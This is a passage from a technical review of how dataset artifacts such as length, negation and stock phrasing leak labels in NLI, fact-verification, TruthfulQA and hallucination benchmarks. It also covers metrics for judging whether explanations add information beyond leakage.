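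The error rates are less encouraging. The older model's error rate was 1.6 times as high on hard examples as on the whole test set, and BERT's was 1.5 times as high. BERT was wrong less often on both, but its errors were still concentrated where the cues mislead.

Reliance on the cues was more obvious in small models. Sanh and colleagues also trained a version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million, and it scored 66.9% overall but 46.7% on the hard split. They examined 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a hypothesis that shared at least five words with the premise.

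For current language models, the most direct evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026). *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Because these models may have been trained on MultiNLI, the study used new examples, with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, and hypotheses written by two other language models. Some hypotheses were written using MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 examples remained in the MultiNLI style and 148 without the cues.

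All eight models did well on both kinds, with 98–100% accuracy on the first and 93–98% on the second. They evidently could draw the inference when the cues were missing. To see whether they could also use the cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, which removes much of the meaning but leaves words like "not" in place. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

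R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, R was 72% on the MultiNLI-style examples and 47% on the others. With three labels, accuracy therefore fell from 100% to about 81% on the MultiNLI-style examples and from 97% to about 63% on the others. R was higher on the MultiNLI-style examples for every model. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes negations and other function words, the order reversed in all seven models tested this way.

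Current models can thus exploit the cues when they have little other information, but don't need them when the text is intact. The comparison is imperfect because the hypotheses without the usual cues were longer than the others, which introduced a new difference, and because a single volunteer checked most of the labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested these models without training them on NLI data. Fine-tuning on thousands of leaky examples would encourage shortcuts much more strongly.

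### Language models write leakier hypotheses

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) found that hypotheses written by language models revealed their labels more than those written by crowd workers, even though crowd workers get tired and want to finish quickly. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, following nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

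The models used a smaller set of giveaway words and phrases than the crowdworkers did, and repeated them far more often. To contradict a caption, GPT-4 tended to write that the people were swimming in a pool. The word "swimming" appears about 16,000 times in the training split of the GPT-4 dataset. Contradictions account for 92% of those uses, and roughly a third of all contradictions in the split contain the word. "Sleeping", the most frequent giveaway for contradiction in the matching portion of SNLI, appears about 1,700 times. With only ten words as features, a simple classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the machine-written datasets but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

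Many of the patterns in the machine-written hypotheses also appeared in the crowd-written ones. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on SNLI's own. The overlap may be partly due to the models and the crowd workers having the same instructions. The sample entailment in those instructions begins with "There", which is a giveaway for entailment in the machine-written data. The sample contradiction includes "couch", which is a giveaway in both SNLI and Mistral's data.

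Checking the labels would not have exposed this leakage, because a hypothesis can reveal its label even when the label is correct. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's examples by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

The models tested date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their writing more. The procedure also encouraged repetition. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse sentences, but each request to a model was separate, so the model had no record of the thousands of sentences it had already written about people swimming. Developers who produce explanations in bulk often work the same way, with one prompt and a separate request for each claim.

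### The datasets re-audited in 2026

Namjoo and colleagues tested a classifier on several of these datasets using their six surface features, such as word count and number of negations, computed from the hypothesis or claim alone. The table compares their results with the accuracy of classifiers that could learn from any word in the text. Those classifiers differ in strength, so their figures are only roughly comparable with one another.

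| Dataset | Accuracy from the hypothesis or claim alone | Accuracy by guessing | AUC from six surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 53.9% | 35.4% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% | 0.591 |
| FEVER | 61.5% | 33.3% | 0.578 |
| ANLI | 42.0–43.1% | about 33% | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | – | – | 0.550 |
| RTE | 47.7% | about 50% | 0.500 |

The surface features predict the labels much less well than the words do. If the scores were normally distributed, MultiNLI's AUC of 0.641 would mean that the two labels' average scores differ by about half a standard deviation, half the gap in the earlier example of 60-word and 90-word explanations. SNLI leaks more than MultiNLI through its words but less through its surface features. The words that reveal SNLI's labels include many content words, such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which the six features don't count. The audit also compares only two labels,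 so it appears to leave out the neutral hypotheses, which are SNLI's longest.

The contrast is sharpest for FEVER. The six features separate supported from refuted claims with 54.8% accuracy using only the claim text, while RoBERTa reaches 79.1%. RoBERTa's knowledge of the world may explain some of the difference, and the way the audit counts negations probably explains some more. The audit counts only 14 words, such as "no", "not" and "never", so it misses "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to", which are strong cues in FEVER. A developer who relied on the surface audit alone would conclude that FEVER's claims leak their labels only slightly.

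Two of the datasets, ANLI and VitaminC, were designed to make shortcuts less useful. For ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. VitaminC pairs claims with passages that differ in small factual details. Both leak less than their predecessors, and in VitaminC negation no longer helps predict the label. The small signal that remains comes from length and related features, and removing them lowers the AUC from 0.550 to 0.503.

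The audit found no leak in RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset. But it covered only 277 of RTE's hypotheses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so RTE could still have a leak as large as ANLI's.

### From hypotheses to explanations

The same process applies to explanations. The writers in these datasets received a label, wrote a text to fit it and fell back on whatever was easiest to write. A language model that must justify the verdict "false" ten thousand times has the same kind of task as writers who must contradict ten thousand captions, and repeated habits have more room to appear in an explanation than in an eight-word hypothesis.

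In fact verification, an evidence passage accompanies a claim much as an explanation does, and its form can also leak the label. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied claims labeled "not enough information". Developers have to fill the evidence field for these claims, and some use a fixed placeholder. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier on scientific claims with this placeholder, and it labeled further placeholder examples perfectly. They then gave it 54 claims with passages that human annotators had confirmed were on topic but insufficient. It labeled none of them correctly and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%.

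Training with relevant but insufficient passages raised the share the model recognized to nearly 70%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, handled the difficult cases well before any fine-tuning, but Qiu and colleagues found that it lost this ability after fine-tuning on placeholders alone. A veracity dataset that gave every unverifiable claim the same stock explanation would create the same risk.

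The standard for judging a partial-input baseline is harder to transfer to explanations. In NLI, the label of the hypothesis being judged depends on a premise that the baseline never sees, so any accuracy above guessing is suspect unless general knowledge accounts for it. An explanation is meant to support a verdict, so even a good one helps predict it. A score of 67% from explanations alone would therefore be much less suspicious than it was from SNLI's hypotheses.

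The symmetric design partly avoids this problem, because an explanation can stay the same while the claim changes. The Great Wall's width and its distance from the Moon explain both why it is false that the wall is visible from there and why it is true that the wall is invisible. If a dataset paired every explanation with both a true claim and a false one in this way, a classifier that read only explanations would score 50%, even if every explanation was full of good evidence. To score higher, a model would have to work out how the explanation bears on the claim. Explanations that open with "Absolutely not" could not be used for both claims, since they answer only one of them.

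## How much do length and style give away in truthfulness and hallucination datasets?

Partial-input baselines can also reveal leaks in question-answering data. Researchers hide the question and test whether a classifier can still pick the correct answer. They have done this most often with TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA mixed one correct answer with several incorrect ones. As Namjoo and colleagues recount, Turner and Kurzeja showed in January 2025 that two tricks could beat this format. The first is to rule out any answer that implies another. Only one answer can be correct, so if one option says the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong. The second is to choose the odd one out. On a question about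 staring at your reflection in a lake, five of the options involve drowning, dying, falling in or falling in love, and the sixth is that nothing happens.

Turner and Kurzeja estimated that someone using both tricks would answer 79.6% of 256 questions correctly, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, scored 66.6% when it applied the tricks without seeing the questions. GPT-4, which could see the questions, had scored 60% at its release. The 66.6% figure is better evidence that a model could exploit the weakness, because the 79.6% figure relies on a person's judgment of which answer looks odd, and a labeling error may have made it slightly too high.

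Neither trick depends on length or style. Both exploit relations among several options, so they fail when there are only two, and TruthfulQA's developers released a binary-choice version in response. They chose each incorrect answer to express the misconception and matched it to the correct answer in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version than on the old one, which the developers took as a sign that models had not been using the tricks. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone scores 50% on the binary version and less than 25% on the old one.

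Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then showed that a model could do well without the questions on the binary version too. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the correct answer given only the two options, and it was right 83% of the time. For benchmarks without a training set, they trained on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. With about 395 questions in each half, the margin of error would be roughly four points either way. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did about as well.

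Some of the other benchmarks they tested clearly leak the correct answer through length and format. In an MMLU-Pro biology question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option is much longer than the other nine. The correct option in a question about entropy is "0", the only one of the ten without a unit.

MMLU-Pro extends the older MMLU benchmark with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Without the questions, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores 10%. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted without fine-tuning, so more than half of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing came from training on the dataset.

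The 83% on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret, because a model can judge many of the answers without seeing the question. For a question about the largest animal in Loch Ness, the correct answer is that it is "probably the European eel", and the incorrect one is "The Loch Ness monster". A classifier might use a shortcut and choose the first answer because it is longer and includes a hedge. It might also have learned that the monster doesn't exist, which is the kind of knowledge TruthfulQA is supposed to measure. Or it might have learned that a benchmark of misconceptions uses famous legends as incorrect answers.

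All three would produce the same score. A developer looking for label leakage needs to know which of them caused it, but the difference didn't matter much to Chandak and colleagues, who wanted to show that choosing between answers is easier than producing one.

### What six surface features can do

Namjoo and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by using a classifier with no knowledge of the world, a logistic regression that receives only their six surface features for one answer at a time. They tested it on TruthfulQA's 1,580 answers with grouped cross-validation. They split the questions into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Both answers to a question stayed in the same part, so the classifier was never trained on one and tested on the other.

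The classifier labeled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance cannot explain the result. They also note that 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, but acknowledge that the comparison means little because the leaderboard models were answering questions rather than labeling answers.

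Qwen3-4B, a more useful comparison, beat guessing by 33 points. The classifier's AUC of 0.715 corresponds to roughly 71.5% accuracy in choosing between two answers, so surface features would be enough for about 21 of those points. The other 12 must come from something else, such as knowledge or subtler features of style. Qwen3-4B may also have relied on knowledge for answers that surface features could have sorted, so its own use of style could account for fewer than 21 points.

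Most of the signal comes from negation. Correct answers contain 0.52 negations on average and incorrect ones 0.15. A quarter of correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of incorrect ones. A rule that checked only for an opening negation, and guessed when there was none, would be right about 60% of the time.

Namjoo and colleagues measured the importance of each feature by removing it and retraining the classifier. Removing the number of negations lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.641. Removing the opening-negation feature alone changed almost nothing, but only because the number of negations also includes opening ones. Removing both features lowered the AUC to 0.592.

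Word count matters much less than negation. Correct answers average 9.4 words and incorrect ones 8.6, and removing word count lowered the AUC by only 0.005. TruthfulQA evidently matched the lengths well but not the negations, so a developer who checked only length would have missed most of the leak.

In TruthfulQA, the word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is because the benchmark asks what happens if you do various harmless things, and treating the word as a sign of truth is useless elsewhere. "Nothing happens if you stare at the sun" is false, but a veracity model that had learned from TruthfulQA to associate "nothing" with truth would be more likely to label it true. On a test set in which Namjoo and colleagues reversed the usual cues, the six-feature classifier got every pair wrong.

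### Hallucinations written to order

HaluEval's question-answering data have a larger and simpler leak. The hallucinated answers are on average nearly five times as long as the correct ones, so a rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the same task, even though it received the question and the relevant facts. Length thresholds also beat GPT-3.5 on HaluEval's dialogues, by 82.6% to 72.4%, and on its summaries, by 67.4% to 58.5%.

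The six-feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 on the question-answering data and 94.4% accuracy, only about one point better than the length threshold. Without word count, average word length and vocabulary variety, the AUC fell to 0.544. Removing the negation features made no difference, so the predictive cues are almost the opposite of those in TruthfulQA.

HaluEval's leak also affects HaluBench, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval's question-answering data without changing the text or the labels. On those examples, Namjoo and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.971. A detector that used the length threshold on them and guessed on the rest would score about 79% on HaluBench overall, assuming the other examples are evenly split between the labels.

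In MedHallu, a medical benchmark, features other than length also reveal the label. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and all six features together give 0.821. If the features were normally distributed and length were independent of the rest, the other five would have an AUC of about 0.77. Trimming the answers to equal length would therefore leave most of the leakage.

Smaller length gaps can still be a problem when researchers use a dataset to study a model's internal activations. Researchers built one set of contrasting answers to find a "steering vector" for hallucination, a direction they can add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behavior. They typically calculate such a vector from the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. Choosing the shorter answer in this set is right 65% of the time, so the vector may partly represent length.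 A probe trained on the same pairs would have the same problem.

These false answers were all written to be false. SelfCheckGPT, another dataset in the audit, contains sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, and some of those sentences happen to be wrong. The six features had an AUC of only 0.580 on it. This fits the idea that much of the leak comes from asking for false text, though single sentences also have less room to vary in length than whole answers.

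### Length in ordinary model output

Length can predict errors quite well when models write longer answers without being told to hallucinate. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which answered questions from three datasets as briefly as they could. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

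When the prompt included five sample answers, response length predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a well-known detector that samples several responses and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.773 and 0.732. Length was thus nearly as good as semantic entropy for Mistral, but clearly worse for Llama.

*The Illusion of Progress* suggests two reasons why hallucinated responses tend to be longer. A model may add detail to keep a wrong answer coherent, and one early mistake may lead to others. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Some of the difference in length may also come from refusals rather than false statements, because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a name or a date. On NQ-Open, a dataset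 of real Google searches, 692 of Llama's 3,610 responses were refusals. They made up about 27% of the responses counted as hallucinations.

Refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral refused only 117 of the same questions and the length of its responses still had an AUC of 0.664. But a detector that flags refusals is not detecting falsehood, so a developer training a veracity model on such data should first separate refusals from false answers.

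In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found a stronger length signal in medicine. They asked six vision-language models to describe everything visible in each of 856 chest X-rays, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. Outputs with hallucinations (including omitted findings) averaged 1,297 characters, and the others averaged 402. Length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 overall and 0.908 for one model, InternVL2. Wang and Li propose using a length threshold to flag outputs for human review.

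However, the type of question affected both length and error rate. Responses to the yes-or-no questions averaged 299 characters, compared with 1,876 for the diagnoses. InternVL2 hallucinated in 34% of its yes-or-no responses, 97% of its descriptions, and 99% of its diagnoses. Based on these rates, a detector that used only whether the question was yes-or-no would have an AUC of 0.90 for InternVL2, almost the same as one that used length. For Gemini 3 Flash, it would have an AUC of 0.91, slightly better than the 0.898 from length.

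Wang and Li checked for this confound by calculating the AUC separately for each type of question. It was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, where length was useless. The high figure for diagnoses seems to reflect a second confound. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, matches the image to a list of findings instead of writing prose, and produces about 128 characters. It hallucinated in 79% of its diagnoses, while the other five did so in more than 96%. Knowing only which outputs came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUC of 0.77.

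The 0.645 for descriptions may have the same problem. Length could still be useful to a hospital that used all six models and all three types of question in similar proportions, but a hospital that used one model for one type of question shouldn't expect an AUC near 0.8 or 0.9.

Longer responses have more errors in data labeled by people. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked every passage that the documents did not support, and a response counts as hallucinated if it has at least one such passage. For Llama 2 13B, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.75, higher than any of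 the 46 uncertainty estimators in the study.

This pattern is probably at least partly real, since a response with more statements has more chances of containing an error. The mix of tasks may also contribute, as it did with the X-rays, if the tasks that need longer responses are also harder.

Within each fifth, the AUC of length fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Responses in the same fifth have similar lengths, so this drop doesn't show that length had no effect. If the hallucination rate rose in equal steps from 27% to 85% across the fifths, knowing only a response's fifth would give an AUC of 0.74. Dividing the data by length therefore can't show whether length causes errors, but it is a good way to test whether other detectors do more than measure length.

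### Why length misleads comparisons of detectors

Many detectors measure length without being designed to. One of the simplest detectors uses the probability the model assigned to its whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a response with 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one with 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12. The detector rates the longer response as much less certain, although the model was equally confident about every token.

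More elaborate detectors can have the same bias. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's internal activations vary across several responses, correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. On data where long responses are usually wrong, such a detector can do well even if the activations contain no information about truth.

The comparison becomes more misleading if the labels also depend on length. Many studies label responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer in the same order. If the reference has *m* words, the response has *n* words and the longest shared sequence has *l* words, the score is

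F1 = 2*l* / (*m* + *n*)

A common rule counts a response as correct if its score is at least 0.3. One question in *The Illusion of Progress* is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A 12-word sentence that gives the author and the publication date scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it a hallucination even though it contains the expected date. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every correct response longer than five words.

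This rule labeled only 7.8% of Mistral's responses on NQ-Open as correct when the prompt had no sample answers, while GPT-4o-mini judged 39.0% correct. The change in labels greatly affects how well length appears to work:

| Dataset | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
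| SQuAD | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.777 | 0.622 |
| TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

*AUC of response length as a hallucination detector, with no sample answers in the prompt, from* The Illusion of Progress.

The labels also change which detector looks better. For Mistral, Eigenscore had a higher average AUC than semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels (0.817 vs. 0.782), but a lower one with GPT-4o-mini's labels (0.656 vs. 0.712). A developer who used ROUGE-L would have chosen the detector that is worse at finding errors.

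GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, but its labels are closer to human ones than ROUGE-L's are. In a check of 200 responses, its agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. The researchers chose responses on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some labeling errors do more harm than others. Suppose that a detector's true AUC is *A*, that a share α of the responses labeled correct are really incorrect, and that a share β of those labeled incorrect are really correct. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the measured AUC is

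0.5 + (1 − α − β)(*A* − 0.5)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a detector with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.71, and one with a true AUC of 0.70 would measure 0.64. Both measured values are too low, but the better detector still ranks higher. The ranking can change if the label errors are correlated with the detectors' scores. For example, ROUGE-L wrongly rejects long responses, so a detector that tends to flag long responses is counted as correct when it makes the same mistake.

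Santilli and colleagues proved that a shared bias of this kind distorts rankings, then tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labeling responses. Length did about as well as the other detectors when the labels came from word overlap or similar measures, but came last when language models judged the responses. This need not conflict with the finding that length rivals semantic entropy for Mistral, because length also had the lowest AUC of the eight detectors compared for Llama, and a detector can come last while still doing better than chance.

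Even with better labels, a detector that only tracks length can score well if length and error are really linked. Comparing detectors on responses of similar length reduces this problem. When Agnimo and colleagues did this on RAGTruth by dividing responses into fifths by length, two detectors based on token probabilities kept AUCs between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral 7B but fell to about chance or below for both Llama 2 models. AttentionScore, which uses the model's attention weights and had a correlation of 0.61 with length, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the fifths for Llama 2 13B, so it picked up something besides length in at least some of the responses.

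*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the same approach to compare a detector called the Latent Critic with an external judge model. The Latent Critic had the higher AUC in all four length groups (0.955 to 0.980, compared with 0.894 to 0.968 for the judge), so its lead is unlikely to come from length alone. The longest group is less conclusive because its outputs range from 174 to 854 characters, and length could still affect the results within it. Among the longest tenth of the outputs, the Latent Critic's AUC was 0.865 and the judge's was 0.803, but with only 31 examples the difference could easily be due to chance.

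## How can leakage be told apart from what an explanation should convey?

A good explanation makes the label easier to predict, so a classifier that reads only explanations can score well even on flawless data. For example, the e-SNLI dataset contains crowd workers' explanations of the labels of SNLI's sentence pairs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the explanations alone, and it labeled 96.83% of the test pairs correctly. A similar classifier that read the sentences but no explanation scored about 84%.

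Camburu and colleagues built a system around the 96.83% rather than treating it as a flaw. The system writes an explanation first and then predicts the label from it. They also point out that an explanation doesn't have to reveal its label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". For the contradiction, a worker could instead write that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which reveals the label but also makes the argument more complete.

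Some of the 96.83% probably comes from how the workers wrote. They knew the label in advance, and the rules differed by label. For neutral pairs, for instance, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, and they had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. Some workers filled in templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11% of explanations that came closest to a list of templates, but looser versions remained. One of the paper's entailment examples is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", and a neutral one begins "Child does not imply daughter".

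### Gains in accuracy

One way to judge an explanation is to measure how much it adds to what the input already reveals. *Simulatability* is the accuracy of a classifier (the "simulator") with the explanation minus its accuracy without it:

simulatability = Acc(*y* | *x*, *e*) − Acc(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *e* the explanation and *y* the label. If the simulator predicts the label correctly for 84% of sentence pairs without explanations and 98% with them, simulatability is 14 points. Explanations that only stated the label would raise accuracy to 100% and score 16 points, more than the real explanations.

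Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction called LAS. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

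Suppose that 97% of explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 12 points, while the other 3% lower it by 4. Simulatability is then 11.5 points, but LAS is only 4.

Hase and colleagues designed LAS for explanations of a model's behavior, so their *y* is the model's output. A variant of simulatability called Rationale Quality (RQ) uses the correct label as *y* instead, which suits training data better.

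The 97% in the example is their estimate of the share of e-SNLI's human explanations that leak the label. With those explanations, the simulator was right 98.36% of the time and the LAS was 4.31 points, with a margin of error of about 2. The 3% that don't leak are about 300 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs, yet they determine half of the score. With one model's explanations, the simulator was right 93.72% of the time, but the LAS was −15.83 because the few explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator.

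The sorting of explanations into leaking and non-leaking is also rough. Three of the researchers acted as the simulator for 600 examples, and they could predict the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that the automatic simulator had classed as non-leaking.

LAS does not separate leakage from evidence, because it counts an explanation as leaking whether a template or a sound argument reveals the label. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, and they found that crowd workers rated leaking explanations higher. A developer who kept only the explanations people rated highest would therefore probably keep more of the leaking ones.

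### New information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, took a different approach and compared each explanation with a *vacuous* one, which merely combines the input and the label in a sentence. For the premise "A dog running in the surf" and the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach", the vacuous explanation is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." REV trains one evaluator on vacuous explanations and another on vacuous and real explanations together, then compares the probabilities they give the label:

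REV = log *p*(*y* | *e*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

where *b* is the vacuous explanation. If the label's probability is 0.6 with the vacuous explanation alone and 0.9 after adding the fact that surf is found at beaches, REV is ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If the added text only repeats the vacuous explanation, the probability stays at 0.6 and REV is zero.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each. Vacuous explanations scored high on LAS and RQ but low on REV. REV's low scores follow from its definition, so a comparison with human judgments is more informative. For 230 questions, crowd workers rated explanations from four sources: people, a model that knew the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. The workers ranked the sources in that order, and REV ranked them the same way, while LAS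 and RQ reversed the last two.

The researchers also used REV to score sentences that contain the answer but don't explain it, taken from a database of general statements. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions. The scores did not always separate the two clearly. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human explanation's 0.48.

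The human explanations in e-SNLI scored only 0.0752 on REV, but this doesn't establish that they are poor. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the low score to the workers' templates, but the vacuous explanations used for comparison may also be a cause. These are paraphrases of sentences stating that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis. If the evaluator can predict the label from these paraphrases, even a perfect explanation can add little. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to REV in general.

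REV also measures how much an explanation supports a label, whether or not the label is correct. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning that two language models wrote before answering commonsense questions. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% versus 77%), but its reasoning had a higher average REV score (0.99 versus 0.92). A persuasive explanation of a false answer can therefore score as high as an explanation of a true one.

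### Unlearning the words that leak

RORA, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, tries to remove the influence of leaking words before it scores an explanation. It has three steps:

1. *Detect leaking tokens.* A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues prefer a simple model because it is more likely to rely on shortcuts than on reasoning. They estimate how much each token contributes to the predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag the tokens above a threshold.
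2. *Add counterfactual edits.* A language model rewrites only the flagged parts of each explanation, once for every possible label. "The answer is True" might gain a counterpart, "The answer is False", with the correct label still *true*.
3. *Train an invariant evaluator.* A larger model learns to predict the correct label from the input and the edited explanations, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not another.

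The training objective in the third step is to minimize

Σ_v [*L*_v + λ‖∇_w *L*_v‖²]

*L*_v is the prediction error on version *v* of the data, and *w* is a multiplier on the evaluator's output, fixed at 1. The gradient ∇_w is large if raising or lowering the evaluator's confidence would reduce its error on that version. An evaluator that relies on the word "True" will be confidently right on one version and confidently wrong on another, so its penalty will be large. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

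The RORA score is the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the original explanations. The first probability comes from the invariant evaluator, and the second comes from a model that sees only the input.

Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models could exploit the gaps left by simply deleting the flagged words. English attaches negation to an auxiliary verb, as in "did not go", so a blank before a verb in an unexpected form suggests that the missing words were a negation.

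They compared the four measures on StrategyQA, which includes the question about Chuck Norris and the horse. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Relevant facts | Facts plus verdict | Question and answer restated | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

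Only RORA scores the facts above the bare verdict. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation leaks, so the non-leaking group is empty. REV gives the bare verdict its highest score, evidently because the evaluator can predict the label more easily from "The answer is True" than from the vacuous explanation, which in this dataset is a sentence such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse".

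REV did better on ECQA, where the answer is a word or phrase that already appears in the vacuous explanation. It gave human explanations 0.284 and the bare answer −0.010, while LAS gave human explanations 0.365 and the bare answer 0.506. However, Jiang and colleagues report that a text that only restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, more than any of the human-written sets they tested.

RORA has limits too. On ECQA, it gave restatements of the question and answer a score of 0.325, not far below the 0.398 it gave CoS-E, an older and poorer set of human explanations for the same kind of question. Its correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was 0.36, far better than REV's 0.05 but still modest. Its scores also depend on the setting of λ. With λ above 100, they declined toward zero because the evaluator unlearned useful features too.

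RORA's detection step can't distinguish predictive words that leak the label from those that are evidence. If "nonexistent" appears mostly in explanations of false claims because fact-checkers often find that a cited study doesn't exist, the method may flag the word and train the evaluator to ignore it. A person still has to read the list of flagged words and decide which of them bear on the claims.

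### Length has no token of its own

None of these experiments tests a leak through length alone, but the way each measure works suggests what would happen. The earlier dataset can serve as an example if we assume that the claims themselves reveal nothing about the labels. Its explanations average 60 words for true claims and 90 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 30.

Simulatability would count the leak as a benefit. The length rule is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the explanations would score 19 points even if their words were meaningless.

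Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) would cancel the gain in accuracy. The simulator would correctly predict the label from the explanation alone in 69% of cases, and these would form the leaking group. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 100% in that group and fall from 50% to 0% in the non-leaking group, so the two changes would average to zero. But LAS would also be zero if the 69% came from clear evidence that a reader could understand without seeing the claim, so the score would not distinguish the two cases.

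Whether REV counts length as new information would depend on the vacuous explanation. If the vacuous explanation already made the label obvious, length would add nothing. If it didn't, as seems to have happened with StrategyQA, the evaluator could treat length as new information.

RORA would probably miss a leak through length. Jiang and colleagues detect leaking tokens with fastText, which averages the vectors of the words in a text. Writing a text out twice doubles its length but leaves this average unchanged, so fastText can't detect length alone. A larger detector might, but it would still have to attribute the leak to particular tokens, and length is a property of the whole text.

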